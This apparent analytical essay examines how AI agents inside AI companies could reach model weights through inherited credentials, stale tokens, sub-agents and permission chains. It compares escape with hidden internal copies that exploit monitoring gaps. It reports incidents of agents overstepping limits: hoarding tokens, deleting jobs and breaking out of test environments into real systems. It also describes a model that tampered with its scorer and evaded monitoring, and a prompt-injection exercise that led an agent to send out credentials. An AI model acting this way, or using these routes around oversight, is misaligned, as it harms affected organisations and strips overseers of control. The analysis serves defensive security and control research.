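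The comparison with human insiders has limits. A company can record every tool call an agent makes and stop the agent at any moment, and an agent cannot physically carry a disk out of the building. But companies protect themselves against human insiders partly through background checks, interviews and legal duties that continue after people leave, and none of these apply to a model. Developers have to rely on tests of how the model behaves instead. The same model may also be running in thousands of sessions, so a bad tendency that the tests miss could appear in any session where the agent has enough access.

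Protections also vary between models. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3. The ASL-2 security standard, as Anthropic set it out in 2025, aims to stop most opportunistic attackers. In July 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8, so newer models have not automatically moved up a level. An agent that can read one model's files may therefore have no access to another's, and a description of its permissions should specify which models they cover.

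### What has followed RAND's 2024 report

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. An interim version appeared in 2023. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary with the same title from Irregular, the company of one of the authors. The attackers ranged from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. The report also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with a preliminary set of defences for each.

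People still use these levels to judge AI companies. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and says that companies at this level can resist conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. OpenAI replied that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said more investment was needed against advanced state-backed threats.

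The public learned of the assessments second-hand, but those about Anthropic are consistent with the company's own statements. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic had stated in April that its protection against insiders was limited, and that limit therefore remained four months later, when its agents were doing more of its research.

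Several works have since developed parts of the 2024 report. The most relevant to internal agents is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, because its main use case is a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. It specifies only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with stronger security features. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft also describes unsolved problems, such as the lack of any mechanism in current chips to prevent a series of individually authorised operations from leaking data in combination.

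RAND has extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details of many of the company's projects. An agent with similar reading access could learn a lot about how to build a model without any access to the weights.

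RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts and uses hardware links that carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks companies could build such facilities with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because they have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software would rule out much of the work that developers now give their agents, such as repairing a test script and rerunning it on the newest checkpoint.

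## How do credentials let an agent reach more than it was given?

Many controls on weights consist of checking a credential. A valid key works the same way whether it is used by its owner, her agent, or a program that found it in an old file. An agent can therefore extend its access without breaking into anything if it has a working credential, or if a program with more authority will act on its request.

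### Working under an employee's name

The simplest way for an agent to get broad access is to run under the account of the person who starts it, as Codex does by default. That account's permissions usually cover everything the person might need over many months. An engineer may be able to restart services when she is on call, read the datasets of two projects and open the code of a team she left last year. If she starts an agent to correct one line of code, it gets all of this access, even though she uses very little of it herself on a given morning.

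When the agent uses her account, the service that receives a command records her name, so nobody can later tell her commands from the agent's unless the scaffold keeps its own log. This also weakens rules that require more than one person. If an agent can propose a change under its own identity and approve it under hers, a system that requires two identities will accept the change even though no second person has looked at it.

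Giving each agent its own identity would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what that identity may do. Inheriting the user's permissions requires no such decision. In its May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic left the choice open but thought the answer might be a blend of the two. Its desktop agent for office work, Claude Cowork, already combines them. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) where the agent's commands run, and each session gets a narrower token that can expire or be withdrawn without locking out the user. Google warns in its security guidance that agents increase the risk of leaking private data because they may have privileged access.

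### Secrets left within reach

Passwords, keys and session tokens accumulate in settings files, old scripts and login folders on machines used for software development. An agent that can read one of these secrets can use it only if the agent's commands can connect to the matching service and that service accepts requests from where the agent runs.

In a controlled exercise that Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt. It could do so because the session could both read the credentials file and connect to the outside address. If it had lacked either kind of access, the attempt would have failed however the model responded.

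The high success rate is weak evidence about the model's inclinations, because the instruction came from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. Anthropic thought a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The exercise is much better evidence that once an agent can read a secret and send data out, the secret's safety depends on the text the agent receives. Staff then discussed the prompt on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, until someone pointed out that some agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

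A network rule can also grant more than intended, because what an agent can do at an address depends on which credential it uses. An outside party reported such a flaw in Cowork. The agent could send data only to approved services, including Anthropic's own, but the rule did not check whose account would receive the data, so files could go to a stranger's account. Anthropic now accepts only the session's own token on that route. It also suggests treating a list of approved addresses as permission for everything an agent can do at each of them.

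### How long a token lasts

A token that lasts for months stays useful long after people have forgotten the task it was for. The lifetime of tokens also determines how many valid ones exist at once. If people and programs create tokens at an average rate of *λ* per day and each lasts *T* days, the average number of valid tokens is

$$N = \lambda T$$

Suppose one engineer's agents obtain 20 tokens a day. If each token lasts an hour, an average of about 0.8 are valid at any moment. If each lasts 90 days and nobody cancels any early, 1,800 are valid. The engineer's work needs the same number of tokens either way, but an agent that searches old files is far more likely to find a working one in the second case.

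Standing access, meaning permissions an account holds all the time instead of requesting them for a particular task, creates a similar problem. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its existing approaches to access and monitoring. As part of that effort, it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Anthropic did not say how many such accounts there had been or how many remained.

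### What a sub-agent inherits

An agent can start other agents to do parts of a large task. Each sub-agent is a separate session with its own context and tools, and its permissions depend on how the scaffold starts it. If it runs under the parent's account, it inherits the parent's permissions. The scaffold can instead give it a token that only allows access to one folder. A sub-agent can also end up with more access than its parent, for example if it starts on a machine whose account has wider permissions.

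Agents that use the same account can still face different checks, because a scaffold can add lists of approved commands or requests for a person's consent on top of the account's permissions. For example, if an account may delete every job on a cluster, one agent's scaffold may require consent before each deletion while its sub-agent's scaffold does not. A parent agent that can choose its sub-agents' settings can therefore give them freedom that it lacks.

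Agents pass each other information as well as permissions. Anthropic sees sub-agents as a useful barrier, because one can read an untrusted document and pass on only the facts. But if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than the raw document, a harmful instruction becomes more credible when the sub-agent repeats it. The main agent may then act on that instruction with permissions the document's writer never had.

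### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before AI agents existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the operators let it write files in the protected directory where it was stored so that it could save those statistics.

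Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same protected directory. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging information.

Hardy explained that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority to write the customer's output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply. He thought the code that wrote the debugging file was not to blame, because it was correct when written and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission for a different purpose.

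The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output in the protected directory, but some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. Hardy's colleagues added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file became complicated, and Hardy counted fourteen logical operators in them.

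He preferred a system built on capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks, and related this to the integrity of information flow, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results.

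That connection is especially relevant to agents because their instructions and their data both arrive as text. Semgrep, which sells security tools and has reason to stress the danger, predicts in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that the spread of agents will create deputies of this kind "at superhuman rates". The comparison with Hardy's compiler is still sound, because an engineer's agent has her authority while it reads files written by people who lack it.

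Inside the company that builds it, an agent can also be the caller. It may have few permissions itself but be able to send requests to a test service, deployment system or tool server that has many. This second arrangement matters more for loss of control because the request can come from the model's own attempt to finish a task, so no outsider has to supply a malicious instruction.

### A path that nobody granted

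Suppose an agent has permission to edit one code repository, a shared folder that keeps every version of a program. Whenever the code changes, a build pipeline runs it automatically to test it. The pipeline works under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. A year ago, one test needed a file from protected storage, so an engineer gave the service account permission to read that storage. The permissions form a chain:

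$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\text{edits}} \text{repository} \xrightarrow{\text{supplies}} \text{pipeline} \xrightarrow{\text{acts as}} \text{account} \xrightarrow{\text{reads}} \text{storage}$$

The agent and the four other items are nodes in a graph, and each arrow means that whoever controls one node can use or control the next. The agent's effective access is every node it can reach by following the arrows. That includes the storage, even though the storage's access list names only the service account. Someone who checked each permission separately would find a good reason for all of them. The pipeline is the confused deputy, because it uses the service account's authority to run code from an agent that lacks that authority.

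To read the contents itself, the agent would need one more link in the chain, such as permission to see the pipeline's output. But hiding the output from the agent would not break the chain, because the agent's code could still process the data inside the pipeline. The table shows some ways to change the chain and the drawbacks of each.

| Change | Can the agent's code still read the storage? | What the company gives up |
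|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's permission to edit | No | The agent's work on this repository |
| Require a person to approve each edit before the pipeline runs it | Only if the person approves code that reads it | Fast, unattended testing |
| Run the agent's edits under a second account with no access to the storage | No | The one test that needs the protected file, unless it runs separately |
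| Remove the first account's permission to read the storage | No | The same test, for everyone who uses the pipeline |
| Hide the pipeline's output from the agent | Yes, but the agent cannot see the result there | The agent's ability to diagnose failed tests |

The second account seems the best single change in this example because it removes the link between the agent's edits and the protected storage, while the agent can still edit the code and see almost all of the tests.

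Many pipelines test a proposed change before anyone reviews it, so that the reviewer can see whether the tests pass. If this pipeline runs those tests under the account that can read the storage, approval has to come before the tests run to protect the storage. A later review would protect only the shared code.

The reviewer must also be willing and able to refuse. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the 93% alone doesn't prove that people were careless. But requiring an approval that people almost always give restricts an agent much less than withholding the permission altogether.

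Real systems rarely have only one chain. If an old token for the same storage also lies in a folder on the laptop where the agent works, the agent can reach the storage through either the pipeline or the token. These two paths share no link, so the company must cut at least two links to block access. This is an instance of Menger's theorem in graph theory: the smallest number of links that one must cut to separate two nodes equals the largest number of paths between them that share no link.

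A check at the storage could still cover both paths, because both end there. For instance, the company might require a second person to approve every read, whichever identity is used. This would cover even paths that nobody has found, but it would also make every legitimate job that reads the storage wait for approval.

### Tokens, deleted jobs and a forum post

The clearest report of an agent actively collecting credentials in ordinary use concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on that model describes "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. Anthropic reported no resulting damage. It did not name the services involved or say how many times this happened, so the rate is unknown.

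According to the same list of findings, Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking when writing code or operating a computer through its graphical interface, and in rare cases it sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the problem. Better instructions helped with coding but did not reduce the behaviour in graphical interfaces. Although the model took more initiative than its predecessors, Anthropic found it less likely to take directly destructive actions.

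In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents did unlogged work on a sensitive cluster. According to ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz, an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task there. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of jobs.

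Staff discovered the agents because of the deletion. A sub-agent that had only read files, or copied a credential for later use, would have left no such obvious sign. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this without a record. The company had disclosed two accidental mass deletions in April, and this may be one of them rather than a third.

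The accident had several causes. The agent's account could delete other people's jobs, the sub-agents lacked the checks that might have stopped the command, and nobody had revisited the instructions that removed those checks. Like a forgotten token, those instructions stayed in effect after they were no longer needed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from running without checks, but when it published the report, its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

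According to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents kept by Oso, a company that sells access-control software, a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's explicit approval. A second employee followed the advice and set off a chain of events that led to a data breach.

Oso is a secondary source with a commercial interest, so the details may be unreliable. If its account is right, the agent needed only permission to post and a reader with more authority who trusted its answer. It needed no permission on the systems the breach affected. A graph of accounts and services would not have shown this path unless it also included the people who act on what agents write.

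### Tests that reached real systems

The largest incidents of summer 2026 happened during evaluations, in which developers or outside testers gave a model difficult tasks to measure what it could do. These incidents should be considered separately because the agents were often instructed to break into something, and they lacked some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. The incidents are evidence of what capable agents can do with an unexpected opening, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent would exploit one during ordinary work such as repairing a test script.

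On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. Mowshowitz points out that much of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's training pipeline, was incidental.

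The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents in that incident shared what they found on a message board, and that agents carried out attacks with the help of exploits others had posted there. The foundation knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. If a hundred agents can each reach a different system and can all exchange credentials or findings through such a channel, each agent's reach can grow towards that of the whole group.

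OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Four of these runs affected the same organisation.

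In each case, the model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The three models that got through were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

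Anthropic considered the four runs by Opus 4.7 the most harmful. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model obtained credentials for that company's software and infrastructure and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that had no connection with the test. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

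Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the denominator includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access. The rate may have been much higher among runs where a model found an open connection and could not complete the task inside the test environment. The figure also counts only successful intrusions that Anthropic found afterwards. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic hadn't noticed either until it went looking.

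These tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incidents do not show that an agent could have reached its weights. They are relevant to internal access mainly because of how the models used credentials. Nobody had planned any path between the model and the security company, but, as in the chain through the build pipeline, an automated system that held useful credentials ran code from an untrusted source, and those credentials gave access to further systems.

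The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic among those involved. Internet access was deliberate in this case, so the incident is harder to explain as confusion about the test environment than if someone had left a connection open by accident. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models that August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

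### Overreach for the task or a goal of its own?

An agent might collect a credential to unblock its task, or because it has a goal its developers did not intend and wants more access for later. The credential opens the same systems in either case, but the agent's reason for collecting it affects what we should expect it to do next, especially whether it stops when the task is done and whether it hides what it did.

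Anthropic said Opus 4.6 behaved this way because it was simply trying to complete its assigned tasks. The company knew of no case in which the model apparently tried to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. That is reasonable evidence against a hidden goal, provided the monitor covered the relevant sessions. Anthropic said it was highly but not perfectly confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that rarer problems might appear in situations it had not tested.

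In the July incidents too, Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models kept looking for the secret they had been told to find, and none copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape the test environment. But false beliefs about the environment explain only part of what happened. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that it was inside a real system, but never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be unacceptable, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

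A month later, Anthropic described two alignment problems in the incidents, as well as security failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause real harm to complete a narrow task. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly describes the models as pursuing a goal after their own reasoning had flagged a problem. In both interpretations, the goal is still the one the models were assigned. Anthropic has an interest in this interpretation of its own models, and in August it was still planning an independent review.

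An experiment offers some support for it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model of its Opus class on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, then put it in simulated situations, some modelled on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. It also tampered with the program that scored it and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

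The result makes it plausible that training which rewards success by any means can produce a good deal of overreach without any separate long-term plan. This model also tried to avoid monitoring for the sake of its score, so concealment alone does not prove a hidden goal. It would be stronger evidence if an agent gathered access unrelated to any task, or kept a credential after the task ended and used it for something else. None of the published cases shows this. In the case of the deleted jobs, Anthropic could not have found such evidence even if it existed, because the records are missing.

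Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's risk report for concentrating on intentional harm when the damage at OpenAI was largely incidental. His criticism is persuasive when it comes to access, because deleting an old token from a shared folder protects a company from both careless and scheming agents.

Motive helps predict when an agent will reach beyond the access it was given. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when a model could not reach its intended target, and the company now advises testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. An internal agent that lacks a permission it needs is in much the same position. Taking away a permission gives the agent more reason to use an old token if the task is unchanged and the token is still within reach.

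## Why might a hidden copy inside the company need less access than an escape?

An agent with more access than its task needs can do ordinary damage, such as deleting other people's computing jobs. It could also start a rogue deployment, either on outside computers after an escape or on the company's own. In 2024 Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the internal version "an underrated possibility". He later wrote that internal copies are probably more important to think about than escapes for a company that uses possibly misaligned agents in its own work, mainly because the two routes require different things.

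### What each route requires

In April 2026 Anthropic described an escape in which a model copies its own or another model's weights to an outside server, sets up a scaffold there, and then pays for or steals enough computing power to keep running. Anthropic (2025) listed the same steps in a pilot risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.

Both documents describe two forms of internal copy. One is a complete instance running on its own accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations. The other is a client (a program that sends requests to a model already running on a server) with specially privileged access to the company's interface. The entries in the table are inferences from these descriptions.

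| Condition | Escape | Complete instance inside | Privileged client inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Permission to read the files, or another way to get their contents | An account that can load them | None, since an inference server has already loaded them |
| Moving the data | A way out for terabytes, despite egress limits | None, if the chips can already reach the stored weights | None |
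| Hardware | Outside machines that can run the model | Enough of the company's accelerators | An ordinary computer for the scaffold |
| Serving software | A working installation on the new machines | The company's own, already in place | The company's own, already running |
| Means of continuing | Money or stolen compute | Chips that nobody reclaims | An identity that the server continues to accept |
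| Safety measures | They no longer apply once the copy runs outside | Some way to keep them from applying | Some way to keep them from applying |

An escape needs less only in the last row. The agent has to get past the company's monitoring during the theft, but that monitoring no longer covers the weights once they have left. An internal copy runs on a network that the company watches, so it needs some gap in the measures for as long as it runs. These measures do not include any caution the model learned in training, which is part of the weights and moves with them.

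### A copy that never touches the weights

A privileged client needs so little because every agent already consists of a scaffold that sends text to an inference server. A second scaffold could run a second agent the same way, with the server supplying the weights, accelerators and software, as it does for an engineer's coding agent. The new scaffold would need an identity that the server accepts and a computer to run on, and a laptop would be enough.

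The client becomes a rogue deployment only if the company's usual logging and checks don't cover its requests, so the privilege that matters is an exemption from them. How hard the exemption is to get depends on where the company attaches its checks. Monitoring built into one coding tool covers only the agents that use it, and monitoring at the inference server covers every client except identities the company has chosen to exempt. Anthropic's 2025 list of safeguards included automatic monitoring of Claude Code, while the April 2026 document refers more broadly to monitoring of "agentic use". It is unclear from either phrase which identities were exempt.

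In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt puts such cases in a wider category he calls violating internal security invariants. An invariant is a property the company needs to keep true at all times, such as monitoring covering every agent in internal use. The category includes full rogue deployments, deployments where some measures are missing or weaker than they should be, and agents that gain permissions they should not have. Greenblatt notes that many of these violations do not require literal hacking.

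The August 2026 accident with unlogged sub-agents at Anthropic seems to belong in this category. Going by the published accounts, the sub-agents did not need to read weight files or take over accelerators. The gap in monitoring came from a person's settings rather than an agent's plan, but an agent trying to get an unmonitored session would have needed much the same gap.

An agent could also set up a client just to finish its work, a possibility that Anthropic raised for internal copies in general. If a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a user may send) is blocking the agent, a client with privileged access is the obvious form for the copy to take, because the agent already has a working model and only needs to use it more.

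### Shlegeris's argument

The argument that internal copies may be the bigger problem has three premises:

1. Causing a catastrophe takes many actions, unless the AI is capable of feats far beyond any human.
2. Starting a rogue deployment takes few actions.
3. Limits on outbound data hinder an escape but not an internal copy.

Amassing wealth, building weapons or gaining mass influence takes a lot of work. A model that did all of it under the company's safety measures could be caught at many points. If it started a rogue deployment early, those measures could catch it at only a few points, because the rest of the work would happen where they don't apply. Given the third premise, a rogue deployment inside the company would be easier to start than an escape.

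A simple model shows how much the number of actions could matter. Suppose the measures catch each harmful action with probability *q*, and that each action is an independent trial. The chance that *n* actions all get through is

$$P = (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 1%, five actions all get through about 95% of the time, but 500 do so less than 1% of the time.

### Does a catastrophe really take many actions?

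Shlegeris limits this premise to models that are not wildly more creative and intelligent than people, which is what he expects of the first models able to transform the economy. He also names a possible exception, which is that a model might undermine the alignment of its successors with a few actions, for example by poisoning their training data. He does not find this case compelling, but says it is the most compelling one he has heard.

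According to a comment under Greenblatt's essay, a single batch of bad training data could have very serious effects, but the company has plenty of time to find it before training the next model on it. Poisoned data therefore weakens the claim that catastrophes take many actions, but it gives the company more time to respond than a rogue deployment would.

The assumption of independent trials is more doubtful. If a model finds one way of acting that the monitor always accepts, its five-hundredth action is no more likely to be caught than its second, so a large number of actions no longer makes detection likely. Shlegeris considers this kind of failure as one way a catastrophe could happen with every safety measure in place. Companies can also miss chances to catch an attack. He mentions that strict privacy guarantees might stop a developer from noticing that outside attackers were refining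 an attack over many attempts. This is less of a concern inside a company that records its agents' work, so the premise seems reasonable there for models of roughly human ability.

### Does starting a copy take few actions?

Shlegeris thinks an agent with direct access to the weights might need only a very short program to start an internal copy with a serious chance of leading to catastrophe. He adds that even a tightly limited copy could be dangerous. With ten GPUs for one hour, it could take thousands of unrestricted actions in sequence to try to get a longer-lasting deployment.

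The hour is realistic because a copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens in that time, enough for 1,800 actions of 100 tokens each if the commands run quickly. The ten GPUs may be too few for the largest models. Two terabytes of weights, the size used in the earlier examples, would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no memory for running the model. Running a complete instance would therefore require more chips, chips with more memory, or compressed weights. These memory limits don't restrict a privileged client, which uses chips that are already serving the model.

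Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Opus 4 fits the premise less well. The company rated each route to harm by how often the model would have to act and how complex the work would be. It rated both an escape and a persistent internal copy as high in complexity, but it rated the internal copy as needing more frequent action (moderate, compared with low for the escape).

Much of the difference arises because Shlegeris is describing the launch, while Anthropic also counts the work afterwards, when the copy has to do something useful without giving itself away to the people around it. But Anthropic also thought that Opus 4's limited abilities would hinder the launch itself, and it described getting reduced safeguards in the first place as a challenge. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, so this judgement applies less to later models, which can do far longer tasks.

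The start of an escape may not take many actions either. Anthropic expected "a fairly small number of highly-suspicious actions" in Opus 4's case. The clearer difference between the two routes is that an escaping agent has to find a way out, hardware and money, none of which an internal copy needs.

How suspicious each action looks also matters. If *q* rises to 30% in the model above, five actions all get through only about 17% of the time, so a few actions may expose a launch that looks very unlike ordinary work. But in AI research, loading a model and sending it text is ordinary work. How much a launch stands out therefore depends on the agent's normal job, and it stands out least for an agent that runs experiments all day.

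### Do limits on outbound data stop only the escape?

Anthropic's 2025 report supports the premise that a hidden internal copy needs less access than an escape. It listed strict egress limits and two-party control over the weights as safeguards against Opus 4 escaping, and Anthropic considered them fairly strong protection against an agent below the level of a human expert. The report listed neither as a safeguard against an internal copy. The premise is plainly right for a privileged client, because only text moves between the scaffold and the server.

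Whether a complete hidden instance needs less access than an escape depends on where the weights are. If an agent's commands run on a machine without weights or accelerators, the agent must either bring the weights to a machine it can use or gain control of a machine that already has them to start a complete instance. Copying terabytes between internal clusters could run into many of the same obstacles as copying them out of the company, if the company limits internal transfers too. Two-party control could also help prevent a hidden copy if the company requires approval for loading weights as well as copying them.

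A hidden copy inside the company most clearly needs less access than an escape in the two extreme cases. An agent that already works beside the weights does not have to move them, and a client does not use them directly. Between these extremes, setting up a complete instance can be nearly as hard as the first half of an escape.

### With and without direct access to the weights

Shlegeris added that whether internal copies are a problem "depends on the API needed in order to do work". An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. He thinks the problem is probably big if agents do a lot of research with direct access to weights.

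An agent can run without direct access to the model's weights, because the model and the scaffold usually run on separate computers. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* (2024) also predicts this arrangement. The table compares an agent whose work removes that separation, like the one that controls the nightly job, with one that reaches models only through an interface.

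| Route | What an agent with direct weight access still lacks | What an agent behind an interface still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | A way out for the data, outside hardware, working software there, money or stolen compute | All of these, and the weights |
| Complete instance | A way to keep safety measures from applying, and chips for longer than its job lasts | Both of these, the weights, and any accelerators at all |
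| Privileged client | An identity or route that the checks do not cover | The same |

An agent that controls the nightly job needs much less additional access to run a hidden copy inside the company than to escape, because the job already has an account that can load weights, chips to run them on and working software. The job also runs the model itself instead of using the company's usual inference server, so any monitoring attached to that server misses it. The agent mainly still has to use the job for another purpose without anyone noticing. Shlegeris thought that if agents had full access to weights and substantial compute, it would be very hard to confidently rule out internal copies, even with a simple monitoring scheme.

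However, the weights on this agent's machine belong to the model under test, which could be a small experimental version that is no use for a long project. The argument applies fully only if an agent has direct access to a capable model.

An agent behind an interface, by contrast, would have to reach the weights before it could attempt either an escape or a complete instance, so withholding direct access helps against both. Only the client is comparatively easy to set up, because the agent's own scaffold already sends requests to an inference server every few seconds. But the agent would still need an exempt identity, which it may have no way to get.

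### How much research can go through a narrow interface?

The value of this restriction depends on how much work agents can do under it. The best example is Tinker, a service that the AI company Thinking Machines announced in 2025 for training and running models whose weights are public. Researchers write their own training programs, which send the service a few basic operations instead of handling the model directly. For example, one operation processes examples and works out how the model should change, and another generates text. According to Thinking Machines, these operations can be used for most common methods of post-training, the training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant or agent.

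Early users did varied work with the Tinker API. A group at Princeton trained models to prove mathematical theorems, and one at Stanford adapted a model to a chemistry task. Researchers at Berkeley ran experiments in which several agents used tools over many turns. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (2025) describes the interface as a promising way for AI companies to reduce how many of their researchers, human or AI, can access models directly.

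This makes Shlegeris's condition a realistic exception, since a good deal of research can evidently be done through a narrow interface. But Tinker's users were outsiders who worked with other people's models. A developer also has to repair its serving software, move checkpoints between clusters and find out why a large training run is failing. Some of that work requires access below any such interface, and agents that do it would keep the access that makes the argument strong.

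A narrow interface is also meant to let an agent train and run models, so the agent could still use its permitted requests to run a second agent that nobody had asked for. But all of those requests pass through one service, where the company can log them, check them and tie them to an identity. If the company exempts research traffic from its checks, perhaps because there is so much of it, it loses most of this benefit.

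### An internal copy could also gain more

Greenblatt argues that a hidden copy inside the company could also benefit an AI more than an escape would. By default, an escaped model would lose its privileged access to the company and have much less compute than its developer. It would probably fall behind other actors with models of similar ability. In the worst internal case he considers, a copy uses a large share of the company's compute, such as 25%, and can tamper with any experiment or training run. He thinks the AI would then effectively control the company's core operations.

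On this basis, Greenblatt makes preventing internal copies a developer's first priority, getting useful work from AI without sabotage the second, and preventing escape the third. This ranking assumes the developer is willing to make a serious effort, such as pausing for six months to deal with misalignment. If a much longer pause seemed likely, he might rank escape second, because an escaped model could make the pause impossible to sustain. If the developer were less willing, preventing internal copies might be infeasible, and he would lower its priority.

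He also calls the viability of internal copies "quite unclear". The worst kind of copy seems most plausible to him once AI already does most of a company's research, when people would know less about what their machines were doing. A privileged client on a laptop falls far short of that case. The kind of internal copy that needs the least access also starts with the least power, and how much it matters depends on what else it can gain access to.

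### How well can models carry out an escape?

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests several steps of the external route. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining weights and compute, setting up a copy on that compute and keeping it there. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing a financial service's identity checks.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and compute but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. AISI used simplified tasks and thought that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

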